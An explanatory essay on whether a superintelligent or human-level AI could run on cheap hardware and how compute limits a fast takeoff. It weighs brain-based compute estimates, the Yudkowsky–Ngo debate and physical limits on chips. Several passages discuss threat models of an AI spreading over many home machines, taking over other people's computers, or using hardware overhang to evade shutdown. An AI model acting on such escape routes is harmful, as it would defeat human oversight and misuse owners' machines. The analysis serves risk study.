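# Can a superintelligent AI run on cheap hardware, and how far does computing power limit a fast takeoff?

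## What is claimed, and which hardware is meant?

The most capable AI systems run in data centres, on large numbers of specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this will last. Some think an AI well beyond human ability could run on a gaming PC or a few scattered ordinary computers, so a shortage of chips would neither slow its growth much nor help anyone shut it down. Others think such an AI would need large, visible installations because of memory, energy or the cost of research. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do the intellectual work of a capable human, including new science.

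Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, has made an extreme and often quoted version of the case for small hardware. In late 2021 he debated Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI governance, in several Discord chats. The transcripts went online with very little editing, so they include hedges typed quickly during the chats.

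Ngo and Yudkowsky had been discussing whether a few great powers could keep AI under control as they had kept nuclear weapons. Ngo asked how much more people could get out of existing hardware by improving algorithms alone, and cited an OpenAI figure of a 44-fold gain over seven years. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could "probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", a processor that Intel introduced in 1982, though perhaps with poorer fine motor control. Ngo narrowed the question to what human researchers might manage, say in a decade without better hardware. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised if the most human ingenuity could ever achieve was "AGI on a home computer from 1995". He did not know whether getting fairly close to that would take more like a hundred years or a thousand.

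Both remarks are about human-level AI. In the first, the superintelligence designs the program for the 286; Yudkowsky did not suggest that the superintelligence itself would fit on the 286. He gave no calculation for either remark. Earlier in the same chat, he had mentioned specific ideas about how to reach AGI other than by enlarging present networks. He said he would not argue from them because publishing them would do harm if they were right, and the argument would be unsound if they were wrong. That may be a good reason not to share them, but the two remarks are still one experienced person's intuition and deserve about that much weight until someone supplies a calculation.

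### Existence, discovery and spread

People who cite these remarks, or dispute them, are often arguing about different things. At least four claims are in play:

- a small program with human-level or greater ability exists;
- people will find it;
- an AI will find it for itself, and so shrink its own need for hardware;
- an AI can spread itself over many cheap machines.

Whether a competent scientist could run as a program in 16 megabytes of memory is a purely mathematical question. That much memory can hold about 10 to the power of 40 million different contents, and one of them may be such a program. Nobody could check them one at a time, so people could find the program only through a series of partial successes, each pointing towards the next. The program could exist without any such series leading to it. Yudkowsky's hundred or thousand years is a guess at how long it would take to find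 the program this way.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether the hardware requirement would fall gradually or suddenly. Yudkowsky granted that great powers which controlled all the specialised chips might keep a well-behaved, bomb-like sort of AGI locked up for seven years while software cut the hardware requirement 44-fold. He worried more about a change on the scale of the start of deep learning, which he dated to about 2006, when researchers found a way to train networks of more than a few layers. After another change like that, the powers would have to lock down individual graphics cards. Ngo did not expect one, because he thought neural networks had improved fairly continuously over many decades. If he is right, observers can use the trend in the hardware requirement to estimate roughly where it will be in five years. On Yudkowsky's view the trend is a poor guide, since the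 largest gains come from switching to an algorithm that does different things.

An AI might find a small design where people fail, because it searches better. Yudkowsky allowed for this by giving the human designers a 1995 computer and the superintelligent designer a 286, which is roughly a thousand times slower at arithmetic. But the AI also needs hardware while it searches, and its first versions may need a great deal. Human-level AI could therefore run on a 286 even if the only AI able to write the program had to be developed in a data centre. Alternatively, human researchers might publish a small design before any AI is good enough at research to look for one. An AI that "rewrites itself" as a small program with a new design is building a successor rather than fitting the same system into less space, so it would also have to make sure that the successor pursues the same ends.

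A program does not have to be small to spread over many machines. A 1,000-gigabyte program is too large to run on an ordinary home computer, but 32 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each could hold it together. Whether it could then run at a useful speed depends on the connections between the cards, which are far slower between homes than inside a computer. A small program might still fail to spread if the machines are well defended or their owners notice it. Survival is also easier than growth, because a copy can sit on a disk without using any computing power, but it does no research and earns no money there.

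A more moderate claim, between the 286 and the data centre, is that a single gaming PC would be enough for human-level AI. This has most of the same practical consequences as the 286 claim, since many households own gaming PCs and nobody keeps a register of them.

### What running a neural network takes

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, that uses fixed numbers learned during training, called parameters or weights. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces its answer one token at a time. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. One operation on decimal numbers is called a FLOP, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 billion FLOP per token. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP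 per second (FLOP/s).

The parameters also have to fit in memory. At 16 bits each, a common format, 30 billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes. Engineers can store each parameter in fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 15 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The model also needs some more memory for the text it is working on.

Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its memory, often limits the speed for a single user. In the simplest design, the chip must read every parameter again for every token. Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB 16123*, a retailer's data sheet for the leading gaming card, gives a bandwidth of 1,790 gigabytes per second. At that rate the card can read a 15-gigabyte model about 119 times a second, so it can produce at most 119 tokens a second in one conversation. Its arithmetic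 units could in principle handle about 28,000, so they would be idle more than 99% of the time. The limit is looser for networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. One reading of the parameters can also serve many conversations at once, so a card that runs one copy of a model can often run dozens at little extra cost, as long as memory allows.

All of this is inference, which means running a finished model. Training, which produces the model, takes far more computation. The computer processes a huge body of text, measures the error of each prediction and adjusts every parameter slightly, which takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, a plausible amount of text for a modern model of this size, takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same gaming card, running at full speed with 16-bit numbers, would need about 270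 years. So a household machine can comfortably run a model that it could not have trained in any practical length of time. Researchers also train many trial models before they settle on one. The computing power used for these trials is called experiment compute, and it strongly affects whether anyone, human or AI, could find a much smaller design.

Estimates of these quantities are far apart. Yudkowsky was arguing against a figure he took from work by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters trained at 10¹⁶ operations per step for 10¹³ steps. Its parameters alone, at 4 bits each, would fill the memory of about 4,700 top gaming cards. A 286 can address 16 megabytes, about a ten-millionth of that. Yudkowsky thought the larger figure baseless because it derives a machine's needs from a brain's, which he compared to guessing an AI's electricity consumption from a human's.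 The program he had in mind need not be a neural network, and would then have no parameters to count, but it would still need operations, memory and bandwidth.

### Five machines compared

| Machine | Operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 PC, 12.5 MHz | about 10⁶ on whole numbers; about 10⁵ FLOP/s with a separate maths chip | typically 1 MB, at most 16 MB | about 10 MB/s | second-hand only |
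| Home PC of 1995 | about 10⁸ FLOP/s | 8–16 MB | up to about 500 MB/s | second-hand only |
| High-end phone | a few times 10¹² FLOP/s | 8–16 GB | about 80 GB/s | about $1,000 |
| Gaming card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 32-bit numbers; 1.7 × 10¹⁵ in 4-bit | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | from about $6,600, without the PC |
| Data-centre chip (Nvidia Rubin) | 3–5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 4-bit numbers | about 290 GB | about 20,000 GB/s | about $55,000, without the rack |

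The figures for the 286, the 1995 PC and the phone are round numbers for typical machines, and the Rubin chip's speed and memory are also approximate. They are accurate enough for the argument, which only compares hardware by factors of ten.

A card's speed depends on how precise the numbers it processes are. Nvidia's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, while Puget Systems lists 104.8 trillion for the same card. Both figures are correct, and HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* explains the 32-fold difference. The larger figure is for 4-bit numbers, and it doubles the true count on the assumption that half of the parameters are zeros, which the card can skip. An estimate of the FLOP/s needed for human-level AI is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which kind of operation it counts.

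The gaming card does arithmetic about a million times faster than the 1995 PC, but its memory and bandwidth are only a few thousand times greater. A program that needs a lot of stored knowledge would therefore gain less from the newer machine than the increase in arithmetic speed suggests.

Consumer hardware is less cheap than it was. Nvidia announced the RTX 5090, its top gaming GPU, in January 2025 at $1,999. By September 2026 it cost about $5,000 because suppliers were diverting memory and other components to AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. In mid-November Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported prices from $6,599 at a large American retailer. German prices had begun to fall by the end of that month. Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) reported offers from €7,176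 including tax, for models that had peaked at €8,600 to €8,900 in the previous two weeks.

The data-centre price is an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reported in May 2026. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72. A rack costs about $7.8 million, or $108,000 per chip including networking, cooling and other equipment. The bare chip, at $55,000, costs about $190 per gigabyte of memory. The gaming card costs about $206 per gigabyte at its current price, compared with $62 at its launch price. Gaming cards are therefore no longer a bargain for someone buying a lot of computing power. They still matter because so many are already in people's homes, and an AI that took over other people's machines would not have to buy them.

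### Takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers differ on what counts as a fast one, though the limit is usually months or less. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* describes the classic scenario, in which a small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. A critical essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, sets a stricter standard, in which AI goes from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. Only the first description specifies small hardware. Speed and hardware size are better treated separately, because a takeoff could be fast inside one enormous data centre or slow on machines that anybody can buy.

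More hardware might speed up AI improvement. Yudkowsky told Ngo that AI should improve faster than human brains did because brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas people could run more and more of an AI. Ngo objected that it was hard to make a finished neural network better by giving it more computing power at run time. His objection was fair in 2021, but developers have since built models that reason at length before answering and do better the longer they reason.

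Hardware affects the speed of takeoff because chip factories and power stations take years to build. An AI that needs new chips to improve must wait for them, while one that can improve through software alone is limited only by the speed of its own research. If the improved program also needs little hardware, it can use the computers that already exist, a reserve known as hardware overhang, before anyone has time to restrict them.

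## How much computation does human-level thinking need?

Most estimates of the hardware needed for human-level AI start from the human brain, because it is the only system known to do the full range of human intellectual work. If a brain performs a certain number of useful operations per second, a computer that performs as many can do the same work, given the right program. That number is therefore an upper bound on the computation required, and a better design might need less.

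In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his much longer study for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compares using the brain to estimate how much computation human-level thinking needs to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to cross that river, but we still don't know the minimum.

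A program that thinks at a human level may be very hard to write, and nobody can directly measure how many useful operations a brain performs. Simulating every molecule in a brain would surely be enough, but it would take an impractical amount of computing power. Estimates differ mainly because researchers disagree about how much biological detail a program can leave out.

Human-level thinking may need far less computation than the brain performs, because evolution did not design brains for science. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, remarked in 2018 that a program can play chess far better than any person with much less computation than an insect's brain performs. Human brains are surely better suited to science than to chess, but he thought it conceivable that a mind designed for science would outdo people at it even if it were no more sophisticated than a crow's.

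### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early estimate by studying the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals changes of light in a small patch of the image roughly ten times a second. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, observed that robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video. A million detections ten times a second therefore take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

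His earlier figure was 10¹³. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had started from the same billion operations for the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons. That difference in multiplier alone changes the answer by a factor of ten.

Carlsmith objected that the retina does more than detect edges and motion, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the output of real retinal cells suggest that the retina alone needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave these numbers little weight too, since the networks may use more computation than the retina's job requires.

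### Carlsmith's count of synapses

Carlsmith relied most on a count of the signals between nerve cells. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre that branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The sum is:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

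= (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100)

= 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One FLOP per arriving spike covers the simplest model, in which the spike changes the receiving cell's voltage by a fixed amount. The upper end of the range, 100 FLOPs, allows for possible complications. Carlsmith thought the range would probably also cover the processing that determines whether each neuron fires and the slower changes by which the brain learns, though he was less sure about learning. He expected other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little, because most are slower or less precise.

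He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He checked this against an image-recognition network that uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and at that rate the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He guessed that such recognition uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and that fully matching people would take 100 times as much computation as the network uses. Those guesses put the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which fits his main estimate, but he admitted that he had more or less made them both up.

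Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) drew on advice from more than 30 experts, who did not agree. It illustrates how little anyone knew with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

A top gaming card performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, so Carlsmith's range runs from a tenth of a card to a thousand cards. His figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take ten cards, or one if 4-bit numbers are precise enough. But Carlsmith warned against reading his figures this way. He assumed that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, and a gaming card may not have enough of either.

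### Byrnes's gaming PC

In early 2023, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, used the brain figures to estimate whether a gaming PC could run an AI that invents new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He assumed that the method for building such an AI had been widely known for about three years, which leaves time to make the program efficient. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090, then Nvidia's top gaming card, would run it at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 would run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

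Byrnes started from Carlsmith's calculation but argued for lower inputs. He thought that 10¹⁴ was a much better estimate of the number of synapses than 10¹⁵, and that one FLOP per arriving spike was plenty. Neurons are very complicated, but so are transistors. Engineers need dozens of parameters to describe everything a transistor does, yet they treat it as a simple switch when working out what a chip computes. Byrnes suspected that much of a neuron's work likewise amounts to a few AND and OR operations.

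Byrnes also thought that copying neurons would be wasteful. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, a programmer who understood the brain's methods could write them for silicon directly, which Byrnes guessed would reduce the computation needed by another factor of perhaps 100. He said he had no justification for that number. If it is right, the requirement falls to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s. He adopted 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a cautious ceiling, slightly above the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s that an RTX 4090 performs.

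Other estimates were far higher than Byrnes's. The median of 108 forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus at the time was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, even though the forecasts were for a less demanding kind of AI than he had in mind. Byrnes suspected that the forecasters were picturing much larger versions of today's language models. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith had interviewed, estimated about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, compared with Byrnes's figure of about one. Dalrymple thought that each small compartment of a neuron has about ten interacting variables that matter, and that they change about 100 times a second. His estimate comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

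Dalrymple's figure is mostly for learning, and he said it would be a lot lower for a brain that only used what it already knew. Byrnes can't use that lower figure, because he considers learning on the job essential to real AGI. But he also guesses that the brain revises its beliefs only when something surprises it, and that fewer than 1% of spikes involve weighing new hypotheses. If so, most of Dalrymple's thousandfold increase would disappear, though neither man has measurements to settle this.

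By Byrnes's figures, even training could take relatively little computation. Twenty years of childhood and education at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of what it takes to train a 30-billion-parameter language model on 10 trillion tokens. A thousand gaming cards could do that much arithmetic in about a week. Raising a competent engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, had suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes had no good explanation for the difference. Evolution may have done part of the brain's training in advance, but he doubts it built in much that a small team of programmers could not work out by trial and error.

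### Ten gigabytes or a hundred

The AI's knowledge also has to fit in the card's memory. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information. He guessed that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and that it holds about 100 times as much of the knowledge found in language models, from grammar to celebrity gossip, as any one person does. By that estimate, one person holds about 1 gigabyte of such knowledge. At least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to store it, so the whole cortex would hold at most about 10 gigabytes. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also add up to about 10 gigabytes, and Byrnes thought that rate was, if anything, too high.

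The RTX 4090 can read 10¹² bytes a second, so it could read the AI's entire 10¹⁰ bytes of knowledge 100 times a second. Typical neurons cannot fire more than about 200 times a second, so a machine that read its whole memory at every step could still take steps at about half that rate. Byrnes doubted that it would need to read everything each time. People often fail to recall something until a friend jogs their memory, which suggests that most of what they know is inactive at any moment.

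In June 2024 Byrnes corrected the estimate after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. With good compression the text of those books might take up only 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes was now comfortable only with a ceiling of about 100 gigabytes.

At 100 gigabytes, an RTX 4090 can read all the data 10 times a second instead of 100. The data may also no longer fit in the card's memory, which is 24 gigabytes, or 32 on its successor, the RTX 5090. Four RTX 5090s could hold it. In a PC with one RTX 4090, about three-quarters of the data would have to stay in ordinary memory and travel to the card at roughly 30 gigabytes a second, so one full reading would take two or three seconds.

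Byrnes also admitted that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs to learn. A brain may keep track of an enormous number of unlikely ideas about the world in case evidence builds up for one of them. He took the bandwidth worry more seriously once he understood where it came from.

Even so, he kept both headline probabilities. He said his calculations left plenty of room for error and that he had already lowered the probabilities to allow for such objections. He expects an AI to work mostly from a small, compressed set of active beliefs, and he expects future researchers to have many ways around a memory shortage. These answers address bandwidth better than capacity. A 10-gigabyte mind fits entirely on the graphics card, so it doesn't matter which parts are dormant. At 100 gigabytes, it runs well on one gaming PC only if most of it is dormant and the program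 can predict which parts to fetch. The 75% estimate therefore depends more than before on a guess about how memory works.

His greatest worry was that AI researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of computation, make up for it with scale, and still not have found it several years later. The brain's figure would still be a valid bound on what is possible, but it would be a poor guide to how much computation existing programs needed.

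### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the efficiency of brains and chips, accepted 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second as the best middle estimate, but he objected to assuming that a graphics card could process them at its advertised speed. Graphics cards are fast at dense matrix multiplication, which uses every number in a large grid. Brain circuits are sparse, meaning that most possible connections between neighbouring neurons do not exist. To run such a circuit on a graphics card, a programmer has to represent the missing connections as zeros and multiply by them anyway. Cannell estimated that the grid would have at least 10¹⁵ connections, most of them zeros, updated 100 times a second, which would require at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

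His other complaint was about memory bandwidth. A card running a single mind cannot read a parameter once and use it for many users, so it must read about one byte from memory for each operation. Matching the brain's 10¹⁴ operations a second therefore requires reading 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can read 10¹² bytes a second, so the job would take 100 of them, or 56 of the faster RTX 5090.

The hundred cards could run more than one mind. In other work Cannell described about 1,000 cards together running about 1,000 brain-sized AIs, or one card per AI. On his account, a mind might cost no more than Byrnes thought, but nobody could buy just one. That restriction matters a great deal for a household PC but hardly at all for a data centre.

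Byrnes argued that a brain holds much less information than its number of synapses suggests, which would reduce the amount of data to read. Cannell agreed but thought this irrelevant, because fast circuits are never compact. For example, some programs store a three-dimensional scene in a small neural network, but they have to use every parameter to compute a single point. A large lookup table takes far more space but finds the point in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain is like the table, so compressing it into 10 gigabytes would save memory but require more computation.

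Byrnes replied that if the brain's bulky storage saved computation, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does, but he estimated that it gets less. If a tenth of the cortex does GPT-3's kind of work and one thought lasts 0.3 seconds, the thought takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP. Byrnes put one step of GPT-3, learning included, at about 3 × 10¹¹, which makes the model ten times more efficient. But just running GPT-3 for one token takes roughly 3 × 10¹¹. If it also learned from the token, the usual rule of six operations per parameter gives about 10¹², which reduces the advantage to a factor of three. The comparison also assumes that producing one token is worth 0.3 seconds of human thought, an analogy Byrnes himself called vague.

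Cannell cited experiments in which the internal activity of language models predicted brain activity in people processing language. He took this as evidence that models and brains compute much the same thing, with the brain using a larger and sparser version of the circuit. Byrnes thought networks with quite different designs could pass such a test, because they would learn similar features from similar material.

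The dispute depends on whether a program can do a sparse circuit's work without copying the circuit. In a reply to Byrnes, an engineer who works on AI chips assumed that it cannot. He allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections, or 68 terabytes in total, and concluded that holding them would take 960 data-centre chips. Byrnes answered that existing networks recognise speech, make sense of images and control robots with between a hundredth and a hundred-thousandth of that memory. This is a good reason to doubt the 68-terabyte figure, though none of those networks had the intelligence of John von Neumann.

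The estimates compare as follows, with a gaming card counted at 10¹⁴ operations per second and memory left aside.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, retina scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | 0.1 |
| Moravec, retina scaled by size | 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Carlsmith, full range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.1 to 1,000 |
| Carlsmith, "more likely than not" enough | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Byrnes, cautious ceiling | 10¹⁴ | 1 |
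| Byrnes, with his further discount | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Dalrymple, learning included | 10¹⁷ | 1,000 |
| Cannell, sparse circuit on dense hardware | 10¹⁷ | 1,000 |

The lowest and highest estimates of the computation needed for human-level thinking differ by a factor of a million. Most of the difference comes from disagreement about what a neuron's activity is for, which faster chips will not resolve.

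### Yudkowsky's objection to all of these

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that brain comparisons are useless for predicting when AI will arrive. He was answering a 2020 Open Philanthropy report by Ajeya Cotra that drew on Carlsmith's work. Cotra's report gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* bases its argument on a comparison with electricity. Nobody expects human-level AI to appear once engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts a brain uses. Comparing operations looks more sensible than it is because people know less about how brains and future AIs use operations than about how they use energy. The more an AI's builders understand about thinking, the less hardware it needs. When they succeed, they may be using more or less computation than a brain,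 and knowing how much a brain uses doesn't tell us which is more likely.

His main example is Moravec, who in 1988 expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010. They did so in 2008, and human-level AI did not follow. Christiano thought this criticism unfair because Moravec had also written that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed only by 2030, and seemed to expect the great changes sometime between the two dates. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI forecasting, defended the focus on hardware. Computing power had grown by many factors of ten and the number of researchers by only a few factors of ten, so he thought hardware explained more of the progress in AI and deserved the most care in a forecast.

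All of this affects the dates but not the upper bound, and Yudkowsky himself holds a strong version of that bound. He is confident that people who understood the subject well could build a mind as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than a brain makes good use of. Neurons are slow, so a brain has time for only about 100 successive steps when it does something quickly, such as recognising a face. It makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by taking each task in turn, but a parallel machine cannot in general speed up a long chain of steps that depend on each other.

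The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish the size of the saving, which could be threefold or a millionfold. Gaming cards also get much of their speed from running some 20,000 small processors in parallel, so not all of their 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is available for long chains of reasoning. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell disputes the related claim that the brain wastes most of its energy.

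### Could a 286 do it?

Yudkowsky's remark about the 286 can be right only if human-level thinking takes far less computation than Byrnes and Moravec estimate. Even Byrnes's discounted figure is at least 100,000 times what that processor can do, and by Moravec's estimate, matching the retina alone would take a thousand 286s.

The usual test is processing live video. A small black-and-white picture of 320 by 240 pixels, refreshed 30 times a second, amounts to 2.3 million pixels a second. A 286 running at 12.5 MHz has about five clock cycles for each pixel, and a single addition takes seven. In an online debate over the claim, one participant calculated what catching a ball would require. Passing a simple filter over one such picture, with nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel, takes the 286 about 1.1 seconds, by which time the ball has landed.

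An engineer who had written vision programs for slow machines replied that nobody would do it that way. A program can sample one point in 16, find the interesting region and then examine only that region. The same filter takes about 70 milliseconds on 4,800 points, which allows 14 pictures a second. Human eyes work similarly, seeing sharply only in a small central area. The critic conceded the point. An AI scientist that reads and writes text would not need video, so the pixel count rules out a careless design but does not disprove the claim.

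Memory is the harder obstacle. The 286's 16 megabytes would hold the text of about a hundred books after good compression. Everything has to fit in that space, including language, general knowledge, scientific knowledge, the program itself and its working notes. Byrnes's first estimate of what a person knows is about 600 times larger than 16 megabytes, and his corrected ceiling is 6,000 times larger. A program can sometimes recompute a fact instead of storing it, but that takes processing speed, and the 286 has none to spare. A hard disk would hold more, but the 286 could read it at only a megabyte or two a second at best. Byrnes guessed that the world is too complicated for 16 megabytes of knowledge to be enough.

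The memory objection is only a hunch, because nobody has proved a minimum amount of memory for human-level thinking. But it applies equally to Yudkowsky's other example, the home computer of 1995, which had no more memory than the first. The 1995 computer's faster processor could recompute more results instead of storing them, so the claim about it is less extreme, but the brain estimates don't support it either.

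### From human level to superintelligence

None of these figures is a bound for superintelligence, since no brain is superintelligent. But comparing brains gives a hint about how steeply the computation needed rises with ability. Von Neumann's brain was presumably about as big as other people's and used about as much energy, so large differences in ability can come with almost no difference in hardware. The human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If this pattern continued above the human range, a machine that could run a mind like von Neumann's could run a considerably better one with a better program, but no evidence from brains shows whether the pattern continues.

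If one gaming card can run an AI as capable as von Neumann, a data centre with 100,000 comparable chips can run 100,000 such AIs, day and night. As a group they might do research far beyond any human institution, even if none is individually cleverer than he was. Byrnes accepts that larger AIs will probably always be smarter than smaller ones. He still thinks the absolute level of ability matters, because an AI able to do new science at von Neumann's level could cause a catastrophe, such as a man-made pandemic, whatever larger machines exist elsewhere.

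A single household machine could also exceed one human mind if the lower estimates are right. At 10¹² FLOP/s per mind, a gaming card can do enough arithmetic to run a hundred minds. Bandwidth would not prevent this as long as the minds shared the same 10 gigabytes of knowledge, because the card could read that memory once for all of them. If each mind kept learning from its own work, as Byrnes thinks a real AGI must, the card would have to store what each one learned separately and would soon run out of memory.

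## What limits do physics and mathematics set?

Physics limits how good a chip can get, and mathematics limits how few steps certain tasks can take. Better software can reduce the number of operations a task takes, but it can't change a finished chip's speed, memory, or energy use per operation. People who argue about a sudden leap in AI often cite the limits on chips to settle how much software could improve.

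### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit. Before the erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. Two possible states have become one. This lowers the memory's entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, by the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. They gain it as heat, and the heat equals the entropy multiplied by the temperature T:

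minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

= 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693

= about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature

An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts. At full speed with 32-bit numbers, it uses about 5.5 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, two billion times Landauer's minimum. With 4-bit numbers, it uses about 120 million times the minimum.

One arithmetic operation erases many bits, so neither ratio measures how much better the card could get. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases at least 8 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes 10 erasures per 8-bit operation, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Real circuits erase far more bits and use extra energy to make each bit reliable.

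Cards also use energy to move data, which Landauer's limit does not cover. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a 16-bit operation takes about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules on a modern chip, while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as doing one operation on it. A card that rereads a whole model for every token uses far more energy on reading than on arithmetic.

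### How much better ordinary chips can get

To make their estimate, Ho and his co-authors multiplied the energy of one transistor switch by the number of switches in an operation, then added the energy needed to charge the wires. They assumed that one switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which is 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum. A bare 4-bit multiplier has roughly 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch in each operation, so their lowest figure was 30 switches. Control circuits could raise that to 3,000.

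"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a middle estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule for the best possible chip of the present kind. Assuming that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, that chip would be 207 times as efficient at 16-bit operations as Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. The estimate could be off by about a factor of five either way, so gains of 40-fold and 1,000-fold are both quite plausible. Graphics chips had been doubling their efficiency every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

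The estimate depends a good deal on this conversion. The same ceiling allows a 1,600-fold gain over the RTX 5090's actual speed with 4-bit numbers, because current chips save less energy on short numbers than the squared rule predicts.

Ho and colleagues left out reversible computers, which never discard information and so could run their calculations backwards. Landauer's limit does not apply to these machines, but nobody has built a practical one. Forethought adopts the estimate that present chip designs could become roughly a hundred times more energy-efficient, and adds that new designs could become about a million times more efficient before reaching Landauer's limit.

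Forethought expects much more from software, about a factor of 10¹². It assumes that a future model, which it calls GPT-6, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴, a factor of 100,000 less. It estimates that better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's would give a further factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰. The factor of 100,000 depends on how wasteful one assumes the future model to be, and the further factor is mostly judgement. Both concern training, so even if the total is right, we can't infer from it how small the finished program could be.

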